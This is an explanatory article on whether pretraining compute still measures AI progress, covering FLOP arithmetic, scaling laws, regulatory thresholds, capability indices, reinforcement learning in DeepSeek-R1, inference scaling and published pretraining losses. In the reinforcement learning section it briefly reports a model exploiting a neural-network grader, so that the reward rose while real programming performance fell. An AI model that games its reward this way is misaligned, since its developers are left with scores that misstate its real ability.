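# Does pretraining compute still measure AI progress? The challenge from reinforcement learning and inference compute

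## What is training compute, and why did forecasters treat it as the measure of AI progress?

Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers perform to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. For about a decade, training compute was the most cited measure of AI progress, and almost all of it went into one stage of training, called pretraining. Since late 2024, developers have obtained much of their models' new ability from reinforcement learning after pretraining and from letting models compute for longer on each question.

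People now disagree about how well pretraining compute measures AI progress. They tend to conflate whether more or better pretraining still improves models with whether a count of pretraining FLOP still shows how capable a model is. Pretraining could continue to improve models greatly while the count became useless for judging their capabilities, for instance if models with nearly identical pretraining came to differ enormously in what they can do.

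### Counting the operations

A language model consists of parameters, which are adjustable numbers (usually billions of them), arranged in a fixed architecture that turns input text into predictions. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of data, and after each batch the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Post-training is all later training. It includes supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, where it attempts tasks and the software makes whatever earned a reward more likely. Inference, which is running the finished model to produce an answer, also uses FLOP, but these don't count as training compute.

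FLOP is a total, like kilometres driven, and is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the speed that chip makers quote. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs at full speed for a week.

To estimate the total for a whole training run, researchers mostly use a rule of thumb from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The training software then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much again, so 4 more. Hence:

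training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For example, OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9), or about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. One A100 chip would take roughly 1,700 weeks to do this at its full rated speed, which real runs don't reach. The appendix to the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has the same calculation. The rule ignores attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. According to the appendix, attention is typically under 10% of the total compute for the models it covers.

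The rule still works fairly well. Many large models are now "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only part of the network, and for these the rule counts only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does this for Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which only 13 billion are active for any token. By this count, training on 17 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about four times GPT-3's total, even though Trinity Large uses less than a tenth as many parameters per token.

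If a developer publishes neither number, one can estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their rated speed, the length of the run, and a guess at the fraction of the rated speed that the run achieved. *AI and compute* (2018), an early OpenAI analysis, usually assumed a third. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, this method gave about 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP and a direct count gave 4.7 × 10^17. One should not generally expect such close agreement. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a quantity that grows several-fold every year.

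### What the compute buys

Pretraining directly lowers a model's pretraining loss, which is its average error in predicting held-out text (text that developers keep out of the training data). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model assigns "chocolate" a probability of 0.25 after "I really like", its loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. A probability of 0.5 would lower the loss to about 0.69. The pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average over all the tokens in the test text.

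Kaplan and colleagues trained many models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss falls as a power law in compute. If the developer chooses the model size and batch size well, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. These gains are small relative to the cost of the compute, but the trend held over some eight orders of magnitude. There is no proof that it must continue. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local empirical fits, with a floor below which the loss will not fall.

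Even within pretraining, two runs with the same FLOP can reach different losses, because one may divide its compute poorly between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase in compute into bigger models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) recommended a larger share for data. It estimated that a model of GPT-3's size should be trained on between 4.3 and 12 trillion tokens, at least fourteen times as many as GPT-3 was. The FLOP count is therefore a fair guide to loss only among runs that use their compute about equally well.

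### Why forecasters and regulators liked it

Lower loss tended to come with better performance on tasks, which made compute attractive as a stand-in for capability. *AI and compute* made this case early. It named three drivers of progress (algorithms, data and compute) and observed that the first two are hard to track, while compute is "unusually quantifiable". It chose compute per model, rather than chip speed or data centre size, as the figure most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. It estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012.

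Later estimates, based on more data, showed slower but still very fast growth. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of training runs, found that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommends "4-5x/year" as the summary and checks that rate against individual models. If compute had grown four to five times a year from GPT-3 in May 2020, the largest model in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, would have taken between 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's separate estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25. The same calculation gives 4 to 8 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra that December, against an estimate of 5 × 10^25. More recently, Epoch AI put growth for frontier language models at about five times a year since 2020,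 and listed xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run.

Training compute appealed to forecasters because it grew steadily over many orders of magnitude, and outsiders could extend the trend with a straight line. Epoch AI called compute "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have", but attributed only about two-thirds of the previous decade's improvement in language models to scale.

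When Epoch AI measured the slowdown in frontier growth after 2018, it left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that DeepMind had trained by intensive reinforcement learning, using most of the compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the growth rate since 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year. Leaving them out was reasonable, since they were very different from the language models of 2024. But AlphaGo Zero was the last point in OpenAI's 2018 trend, so the early counts included reinforcement learning, and the trend of later years was clean partly because reinforcement learning was rare.

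Both the EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order used training compute thresholds to pick out models for scrutiny. A law needs a test that companies can apply before they build a model, and a developer can calculate training compute in advance from the planned model size and quantity of data, while benchmark scores are available only once the model exists. Training compute can also be compared across developers. Heim and Koessler add that cloud providers can check compute use without seeing the developer's architecture or data, and that a company can't easily cheat, since with methods held fixed, less compute means a weaker model. The burden also falls on companies that can afford it, because Heim and Koessler estimate that the chip time for a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and ten times that for 10^26.

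Training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Because none of these correlations is tight, Heim and Koessler called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, suitable as a first filter.

They also advised regulators to count pretraining alone. This seemed harmless because, according to Epoch AI, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the AI Act was drafted. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Scaling laws also described pretraining, and measuring every fine-tuned version again would be burdensome.

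Yet the same paper cites estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Post-training was thus already improving models far more than its 1% share of compute would suggest. This presumably did little to distort comparisons between models as long as most developers did a similar, small amount of post-training. Heim and Koessler recognized that pretraining might become less crucial to a model's final capabilities, and expected any such shift to be gradual.

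### Measuring capability without compute

Testing whether compute still tracks progress requires a measure of progress that does not include compute. Two such measures are widely used.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Each model has an unknown capability C, and each benchmark has an unknown difficulty D and slope α. The expected score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the sets of models tested on different benchmarks overlap, the index can compare two models that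 have no benchmark in common. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute.

Epoch AI scores models on an arbitrary scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Scores range from 126 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 162 for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. A single score cannot show which tasks a model is especially good at, and developers can inflate it by tuning the model to popular benchmarks.

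The time horizon comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of them, ran each model about eight times per task, and fitted a curve of success against human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It was 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. Over that period, the horizon of frontier models doubled roughly every seven months. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of the measure, gives a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4.

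A model with a two-hour time horizon fails half of two-hour tasks, so it can't be trusted with jobs of that length. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter. The measure has also become less reliable for the best models, because few test tasks remain that they can't do. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. Still, the two measures broadly agree. Ho and colleagues could predict the logarithm of the time horizon from their capability scores with an R² of 0.85, and when Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon.

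### The release of o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1 and released an early version, o1-preview. It was OpenAI's first reasoning model, meaning one trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each.

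OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that the model's performance rose consistently with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking about each question. OpenAI wrote that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining". If this was right, developers had two more ways to turn compute into capability that a count of pretraining FLOP would not include.

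OpenAI did not disclose how much compute it used to train o1. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1 started from GPT-4o and that its reasoning training used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. If so, the two models have the same pretraining compute and nearly the same total training compute. Scores on the ECI rose about 3 points from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, which took fourteen months, and about 14 points from GPT-4o to the full o1, released that December.

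## How do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning turn compute into capability?

Reinforcement learning and inference, the two uses of compute that a pretraining count misses, are closely connected. As models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, they write more before they answer, which usually improves their answers. Developers and users can therefore keep improving performance after training has ended by using more compute on each answer.

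### Learning from checked attempts

Most developers disclose little about how they train reasoning models. The main exception is DeepSeek, a Chinese company, which described its methods in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). One of its models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without imitating worked examples first. Its training repeated four steps:

1. The software drew a batch of problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic, all with answers that a program could check.
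2. The model wrote 16 rollouts for each problem. A rollout is one complete attempt, with a chain of thought and a final answer. The 16 differ because the model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated.
3. A program gave each rollout a reward. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one and awarded 1 or 0. In coding it ran the submitted program on test cases.
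4. The software adjusted the parameters so that the better rollouts became more probable and the worse ones less probable.

The program also rewarded the right format, but the reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check automatically. It also avoided using a neural network to grade reasoning, because a model in a long training run tends to find and exploit the grader's mistakes. This happened when DeepSeek used a neural network to grade helpfulness. The reward went up while performance on programming contests went down.

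In step 4, the software has to decide how strongly to push each rollout. R1-Zero used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each rollout with the others on the same problem. If the G rollouts in a group earn rewards r_1, …, r_G, the "advantage" of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

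where std is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one of the 16 is right, its advantage is +3.87. A rare success therefore gets a stronger push than a common one.

The software then changes the parameters to increase the average of A_i times the ratio of the rollout's probability under the new parameters to its probability under the old ones. It limits how much a large change in this ratio can count, so that one batch can't change the model too much, and subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead,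 which saves compute and memory. DeepSeek adds that the final reward is especially hard to predict during long reasoning, because the model may later retract what it wrote.

If all 16 rollouts are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore needs a pretrained model that already succeeds some of the time. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* makes the same point and describes getting a good, cheap base model as most of the difficulty. DeepSeek similarly explains that its pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to pick out. Better pretraining can thus make later training more productive.

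Reinforcement learning also depends on attempts being quick to run and easy to check. Epoch AI notes that a robot arm may take minutes to attempt loading a dishwasher once, and that judging a video edit requires expensive human review. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took so long to run, and its gains there were correspondingly modest. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, its reasoning model R1 solved 49.2%, against 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base. The gap was larger on the 2024 AIME, a math competition, where R1 scored 79.8% and V3 39.2%.

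### What R1-Zero learned

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any token. DeepSeek trained it for 10,400 steps, using 32 problems per step. Its average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On MATH, an older set of competition problems, accuracy on the easier levels quickly reached 90 to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

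The 2024 AIME took place before DeepSeek's pretraining data ended, so some of its problems may have been in that data. DeepSeek filtered out matching text but says it could not catch paraphrases. But memorisation probably isn't the main explanation for R1-Zero's improvement. The base model was trained on the same data and scored only 15.6% on the AIME, and R1-Zero scored 88.1% on a Chinese olympiad held after the data ended.

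The rollouts also grew longer throughout training, although the reward did not depend on length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum length of a rollout from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and length both jumped. Reinforcement learning had taught the model to use more inference compute, which makes it hard to say how much of the gain came from the training and how much from the longer answers.

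Developers can train other models on the outputs of such a run. To make R1, DeepSeek collected about 800,000 example answers and fine-tuned the base model on them before a final round of reinforcement learning. About 600,000 of the examples were correct reasoning from an intermediate model. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on the same examples, and they became strong reasoners too. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, so training the large model on them for even three passes takes less than 0.1% of its pretraining compute. Epoch AI suggests that this may be why OpenAI keeps its models' reasoning secret.

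### The arithmetic of a reinforcement learning run

To generate a token, a model needs about 2 FLOP per active parameter. The update then treats the finished rollout much like pretraining text, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Together:

RL FLOP ≈ 8 × active parameters × tokens in all rollouts

Take a model with 40 billion active parameters and 100,000 problems. If it writes 16 rollouts of 10,000 tokens for each problem, and goes through the whole set 10 times, it generates 160 billion tokens. The run takes 8 × (40 × 10^9) × (160 × 10^9), or about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24, so reinforcement learning adds only 1.4%. (Running a reference copy of the model over the rollouts adds roughly another 2 FLOP per parameter per token.)

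The compute required is proportional to each of these quantities, and a developer can raise several at once. With ten times as many problems and rollouts ten times as long, the same model would need 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than its pretraining used. Its pretraining compute would not change.

The most commonly quoted estimate for R1-Zero is that reinforcement learning took a fifth as much compute as pretraining. It comes from Epoch AI, which in January 2025 estimated 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP for reinforcement learning, compared with 3 × 10^24 for pretraining. DeepSeek had not yet published its batch sizes, so Epoch AI assumed 1,024 problems per step and 64 rollouts per problem, as in DeepSeek's earlier work, and called this the largest uncertainty. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* repeated the estimate, again with a warning.

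Epoch AI's estimate now looks much too high. The current version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports 32 problems per training step and 16 rollouts per problem, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total, a hundredth of what Epoch AI had assumed. It also reports that reinforcement learning took 101,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s. Pretraining took 2,664,000 hours on the same type of chip, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so reinforcement learning used 3.8% as much chip time.

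Reinforcement learning's share was even smaller when measured in FLOP. With the published batch sizes and Epoch AI's guess of 4,000 tokens for the average rollout, the formula gives about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.2% of pretraining. An average of 10,000 tokens would make it 0.5%. If these estimates are right, each FLOP of reinforcement learning took roughly 8 to 20 times as much chip time as a FLOP of pretraining. That is plausible, because a model must write a rollout one token at a time, and chips can sit partly idle while the longest rollouts finish. Reinforcement learning's share of compute therefore depends a good deal on whether it is measured in FLOP or chip hours.

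### Spending compute on the answer

A model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic per token, so the simplest way for it to work longer on a question is to write a longer chain of thought. This lets it break the problem into steps, check them and start again if something went wrong. Epoch AI notes that earlier models such as the original GPT-4 gained little when users simply asked them to think for longer, and that reinforcement learning made longer thinking more useful.

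At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 40 billion active parameters uses 4 × 10^13 FLOP for a 500-token answer and 8 × 10^14 for one of 10,000 tokens. Attention adds to this, and the compute it uses per token grows with the length of the text, so doubling the length of an answer more than doubles the total compute. The length at which attention becomes significant depends on the architecture. Epoch AI calculates that attention uses as much compute as the rest of the model's arithmetic after about 5,000 tokens in DeepSeek-V3, but only after about 50,000 in Meta's Llama 3 70B.

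One can also ask the model the same question many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has an 81% chance of getting at least one right answer in 32 attempts, and an over 99% chance in 100 attempts.

On real benchmarks the gains come more slowly, because p varies from problem to problem. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an open model from DeepSeek up to 250 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite, another set of real software problems. It solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. If every issue had had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them, so the model evidently had almost no chance on many. Across several tasks,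 the researchers found that coverage c, the share of problems with at least one right attempt, roughly follows log(c) ≈ a·k^b, where k is the number of attempts and a and b are fitted constants. They describe the fit as less exact than the scaling laws for training. Repeated attempts also can't help a model whose p is zero. The Pythia models, which had seen less code in training, solved none of a set of programming contest problems even with 10,000 attempts at each.

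High coverage is useful only if someone can tell which attempt is right. In the example with 32 attempts, fewer than two are right on average, and the user has to find them among about thirty wrong ones. A program can do this for code with good tests or for a formal proof. Without such a program, people commonly take the most frequent answer. This works if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. But if the right answer turns up 5% of the time and a particular mistake 20% of the time, more attempts make the most frequent answer more likely to be wrong.

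Brown and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B up to 10,000 attempts at problems from MATH. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best accuracy from selecting an answer by voting or with a learned grader rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting still helps at small scale, where it raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%. Sampling on a massive scale helps mainly where answers are easy to check, which is also where reinforcement learning works best.

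A grader can do more if it scores unfinished solutions. In guided search, the model writes several possible next steps, the grader scores each one, and the software extends the highest-scoring ones and drops the rest. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained such a grader without human labels. They had the model finish the problem several times from each step of a solution, and estimated how good the step was from how often the model succeeded. They had first trained a grader on public human labels for a different model's solutions, but it was easy to fool, even when it only chose among complete answers.

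Several copies of a model can also divide a task between them. In *RL for LLMs*, a set of lecture slides from 2026, Noam Brown of OpenAI (not the Brown of *Large Language Monkeys*) points out that a chain of thought is serial, so the waiting time eventually becomes the bottleneck. By his account, o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes, and the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. Scaffolds, which are programs that call a model repeatedly and keep track of its work, now run for days or weeks. Independent attempts run in parallel but use compute less efficiently, since they repeat much of the same work. Agents that share their findings might avoid some of the waiting and some of the repetition.

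### How much training can inference replace?

Researchers were measuring this trade-off before reasoning models existed. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 small networks with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning a game by self-play, and rated them by playing them against each other and against a program that plays perfectly. AlphaZero looks ahead through a tree of possible moves, so Jones could vary the compute a trained network used per move by letting it examine from 1 to 512 positions.

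On a 9 × 9 Hex board, a network with ten times as much training compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the compute per move. This tradeoff held until the search covered only a single position. Jones was surprised that training and search compute were so easy to exchange. He thought it was because search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position that might arise. Hex has simple rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, so language models might not behave the same way.

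Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI compared a wider range of techniques in 2023. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates of how far each technique can stretch the trade, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Largest change in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 | 0.7 |
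| Tree search, as in board games | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pruning (removing parameters) | about 1 | about 1 |
| Repeated sampling with cheap checking | 3 | 6 |
| Repeated sampling with expensive checking | 1 | 1.45 |

When checking answers takes little compute, a developer could cut training compute by up to a factor of 1,000, but would need a million times more inference compute. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expected each technique to save about one order of magnitude of either kind of compute in exchange for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of the other. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* draws on their study and Jones's to estimate that ten times more inference compute is equivalent to roughly 3 to 10 times more pretraining compute.

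These rates compare multiples, so whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many questions the model will answer. Epoch AI considers a developer that spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference, and can cut inference to a tenth by training ten times as much. The trade gives the same performance for 10 + 10 = 20 units instead of 101. More generally, if β orders of magnitude of training compute replace α of inference compute, total compute is lowest when training takes a share α/(α + β), which is half when the rate is even. The 40-billion-parameter model above would reach this balance after about 4.5 billion answers of 10,000 tokens each. A developer that expects far fewer answers should train less and have the model reason longer. The rule assumes that more of one kind of compute can still replace the other, and every technique eventually reaches a limit.

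Snell and colleagues tested the trade directly on a language model, Google's PaLM 2-S*, using 500 problems from MATH. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts, then compared ways of spending the same inference budget. On easier problems, the model did best by revising its first answer, since that answer was usually on the right track. Fresh attempts or guided search helped more on harder problems. By choosing the method to suit the difficulty, they needed about a quarter of the compute to match the usual approach of generating N answers and keeping the one the grader scores highest.

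They also compared the small model with one about 14 times larger that answered only once, with the same total FLOP for pretraining and inference combined. The small model did better on problems where it already had some success. On the hardest problems, extra inference helped very little, and the larger model did better. The larger model's advantage on hard problems also grew as the expected number of answers rose relative to pretraining. These results somewhat overstate the benefit of inference, because the researchers fine-tuned the small model to revise and grade answers, and left the compute for the 2,048 attempts out of the budget.

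Later work on mathematics reported even larger substitutions. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters outscored one with 405 billion on MATH-500, given a suitable grader and search method. But the best method depended heavily on the model, the grader and the difficulty of the problem. The grader is also a trained model, and the small model's compute count excludes it. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared methods using over 30 billion tokens generated by eight open models on four sets of reasoning problems. No method was best in every case, but with the best method for each type of model, performance kept rising as the compute budget grew.

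*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) groups a broader set of models by training compute and compares how many tokens the best of each group needed to reach the same score. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, models trained with around 10^25 FLOP reached 70% with about 111,000 tokens, while models trained with around 10^24 needed 1.6 million. The paper describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but these two figures differ by a factor of 14, almost the same as Jones found for Hex. The agreement with Jones may be partly luck, since models with more training compute can differ in other ways, such as better data, and tokens are an imperfect measure of inference compute because larger models use more FLOP per token.

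There is less evidence on long tasks and agents. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, at three reasoning-effort settings. The larger model had about nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, its score rose about five times as much per extra token as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service with tools, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally had the advantage on harder benchmarks, and he suspects this is also true of longer tasks. Two models are a small sample, but the pattern fits what Snell and colleagues saw on their hardest problems. A weak model can catch up on easy tasks by using more compute per answer, but on hard tasks the extra compute seems to help the stronger model more.

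### A curve instead of a score

When models gave one short answer, a single point could show a model's score and training FLOP. R1-Zero and its base model share the same 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, but the AIME score rises from 15.6% before reinforcement learning to 77.9% after it, and to 86.7% with voting across multiple answers. Counting the reinforcement learning would barely increase the training total, and voting requires no further training. A reasoning model is more naturally described by a curve showing its performance at each level of compute per question.

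When two such curves cross, it is unclear which model is more capable. With one attempt each, GPT-4o beat the open models that Brown and colleagues tested on all five of their tasks. With enough attempts, the open models overtook GPT-4o's single-attempt score on every task, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. When the researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B equal inference FLOP, the smaller model solved more problems in three sets of mathematics tasks, while the larger one usually did better on programming contests. Rankings can also change when models are compared by price. Five attempts per issue with the cheaper DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

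Training compute still helps to predict benchmark scores. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models trained with more compute scored higher at any given number of tokens, and every curve of score against tokens eventually flattened. However, the curves also moved upwards from one half-year to the next, and on most benchmarks later models could use more tokens before their scores levelled off. A forecaster would therefore need to know a model's training compute, when the developer trained it, and how much its users will spend on inference.

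Noam Brown concludes that evaluators should report scores as a function of compute or time. He is particularly worried about tests for dangerous capabilities, which typically use less than $100 of inference, although a state could easily spend $10 million. Evaluators could measure performance at low budgets and extrapolate. For very long tasks even extrapolation is uncertain, and he thinks the only sure way to find out what a model will do after a month of work is to run it for that long.

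## Did better pretraining explain the gains since 2023?

Better pretraining explains very little of the gains in OpenAI's models up to the end of 2025. Their pretraining loss hardly moved after GPT-4, while their scores on capability tests rose faster than before. In 2026 the loss began to fall steeply, but capability scores stayed on roughly their earlier trend. Outsiders learned this only in late 2026, when OpenAI and then Anthropic published figures that AI companies normally keep secret.

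### Two series of losses

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that most modern AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a model to predict a very large body of data. If so, one should track how well the model predicts. He acknowledged that the figures would help competitors, but he wanted developers to agree on shared limits based partly on loss.

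According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out text from its own codebase. Weights & Biases explains, in an account of how OpenAI built GPT-4.5, that models trained on much of the internet have often seen public benchmark questions or close variants. The GPT-4.5 team therefore tested the model on internal code that it had kept out of the training data.

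According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the correct tokens is e^(−loss). It was 0.37 for GPT-3.5, 0.40 for GPT-4 and 0.47 for the later model.

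These losses are for base models, before any reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI, letting a model write a chain of thought doesn't lower them. The series therefore isolates pretraining's contribution, which benchmark scores can't do.

Anthropic responded on 4 December with its own loss curve. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, led the 2020 study of scaling laws. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool, such as for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but doubts that it would work well as the only basis for a limit. Each company measured loss on its own code, so readers can compare how fast the two curves fall but not their heights.

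### Flat loss, rising scores

Kaplan's article also pairs losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists the pairs:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
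| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same as the next two | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same | 140 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, which fits Epoch AI's guess that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. Yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher, close to the 14-point gap on the public index. o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

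GPT-4.5 is the most informative entry because OpenAI improved it mainly through pretraining. It was a larger model without o1's reasoning training, and it had the lowest loss of the four. It beat GPT-4o by 10 points, so better pretraining still improved performance. But o3 beat it by 12 points despite a clearly worse loss. Ranking the four models by pretraining loss would therefore put the second-weakest first.

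The same comparison gives a rough estimate of how many points a reduction in loss adds. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, the 0.002 difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 accounts for less than one of the 22 points between them. The rate comes from a single pair of models, which also differed in their post-training, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more to change the conclusion.

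Anthropic's models followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Scores rose 10 points in the eight months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the models' losses stayed almost equal. Most of the gain came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which was Anthropic's first model that could reason at length before answering. But 3 of the points came earlier, with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 (usually called "Claude 3.6"), which had no reasoning mode, so long chains of thought can't explain the whole gain.

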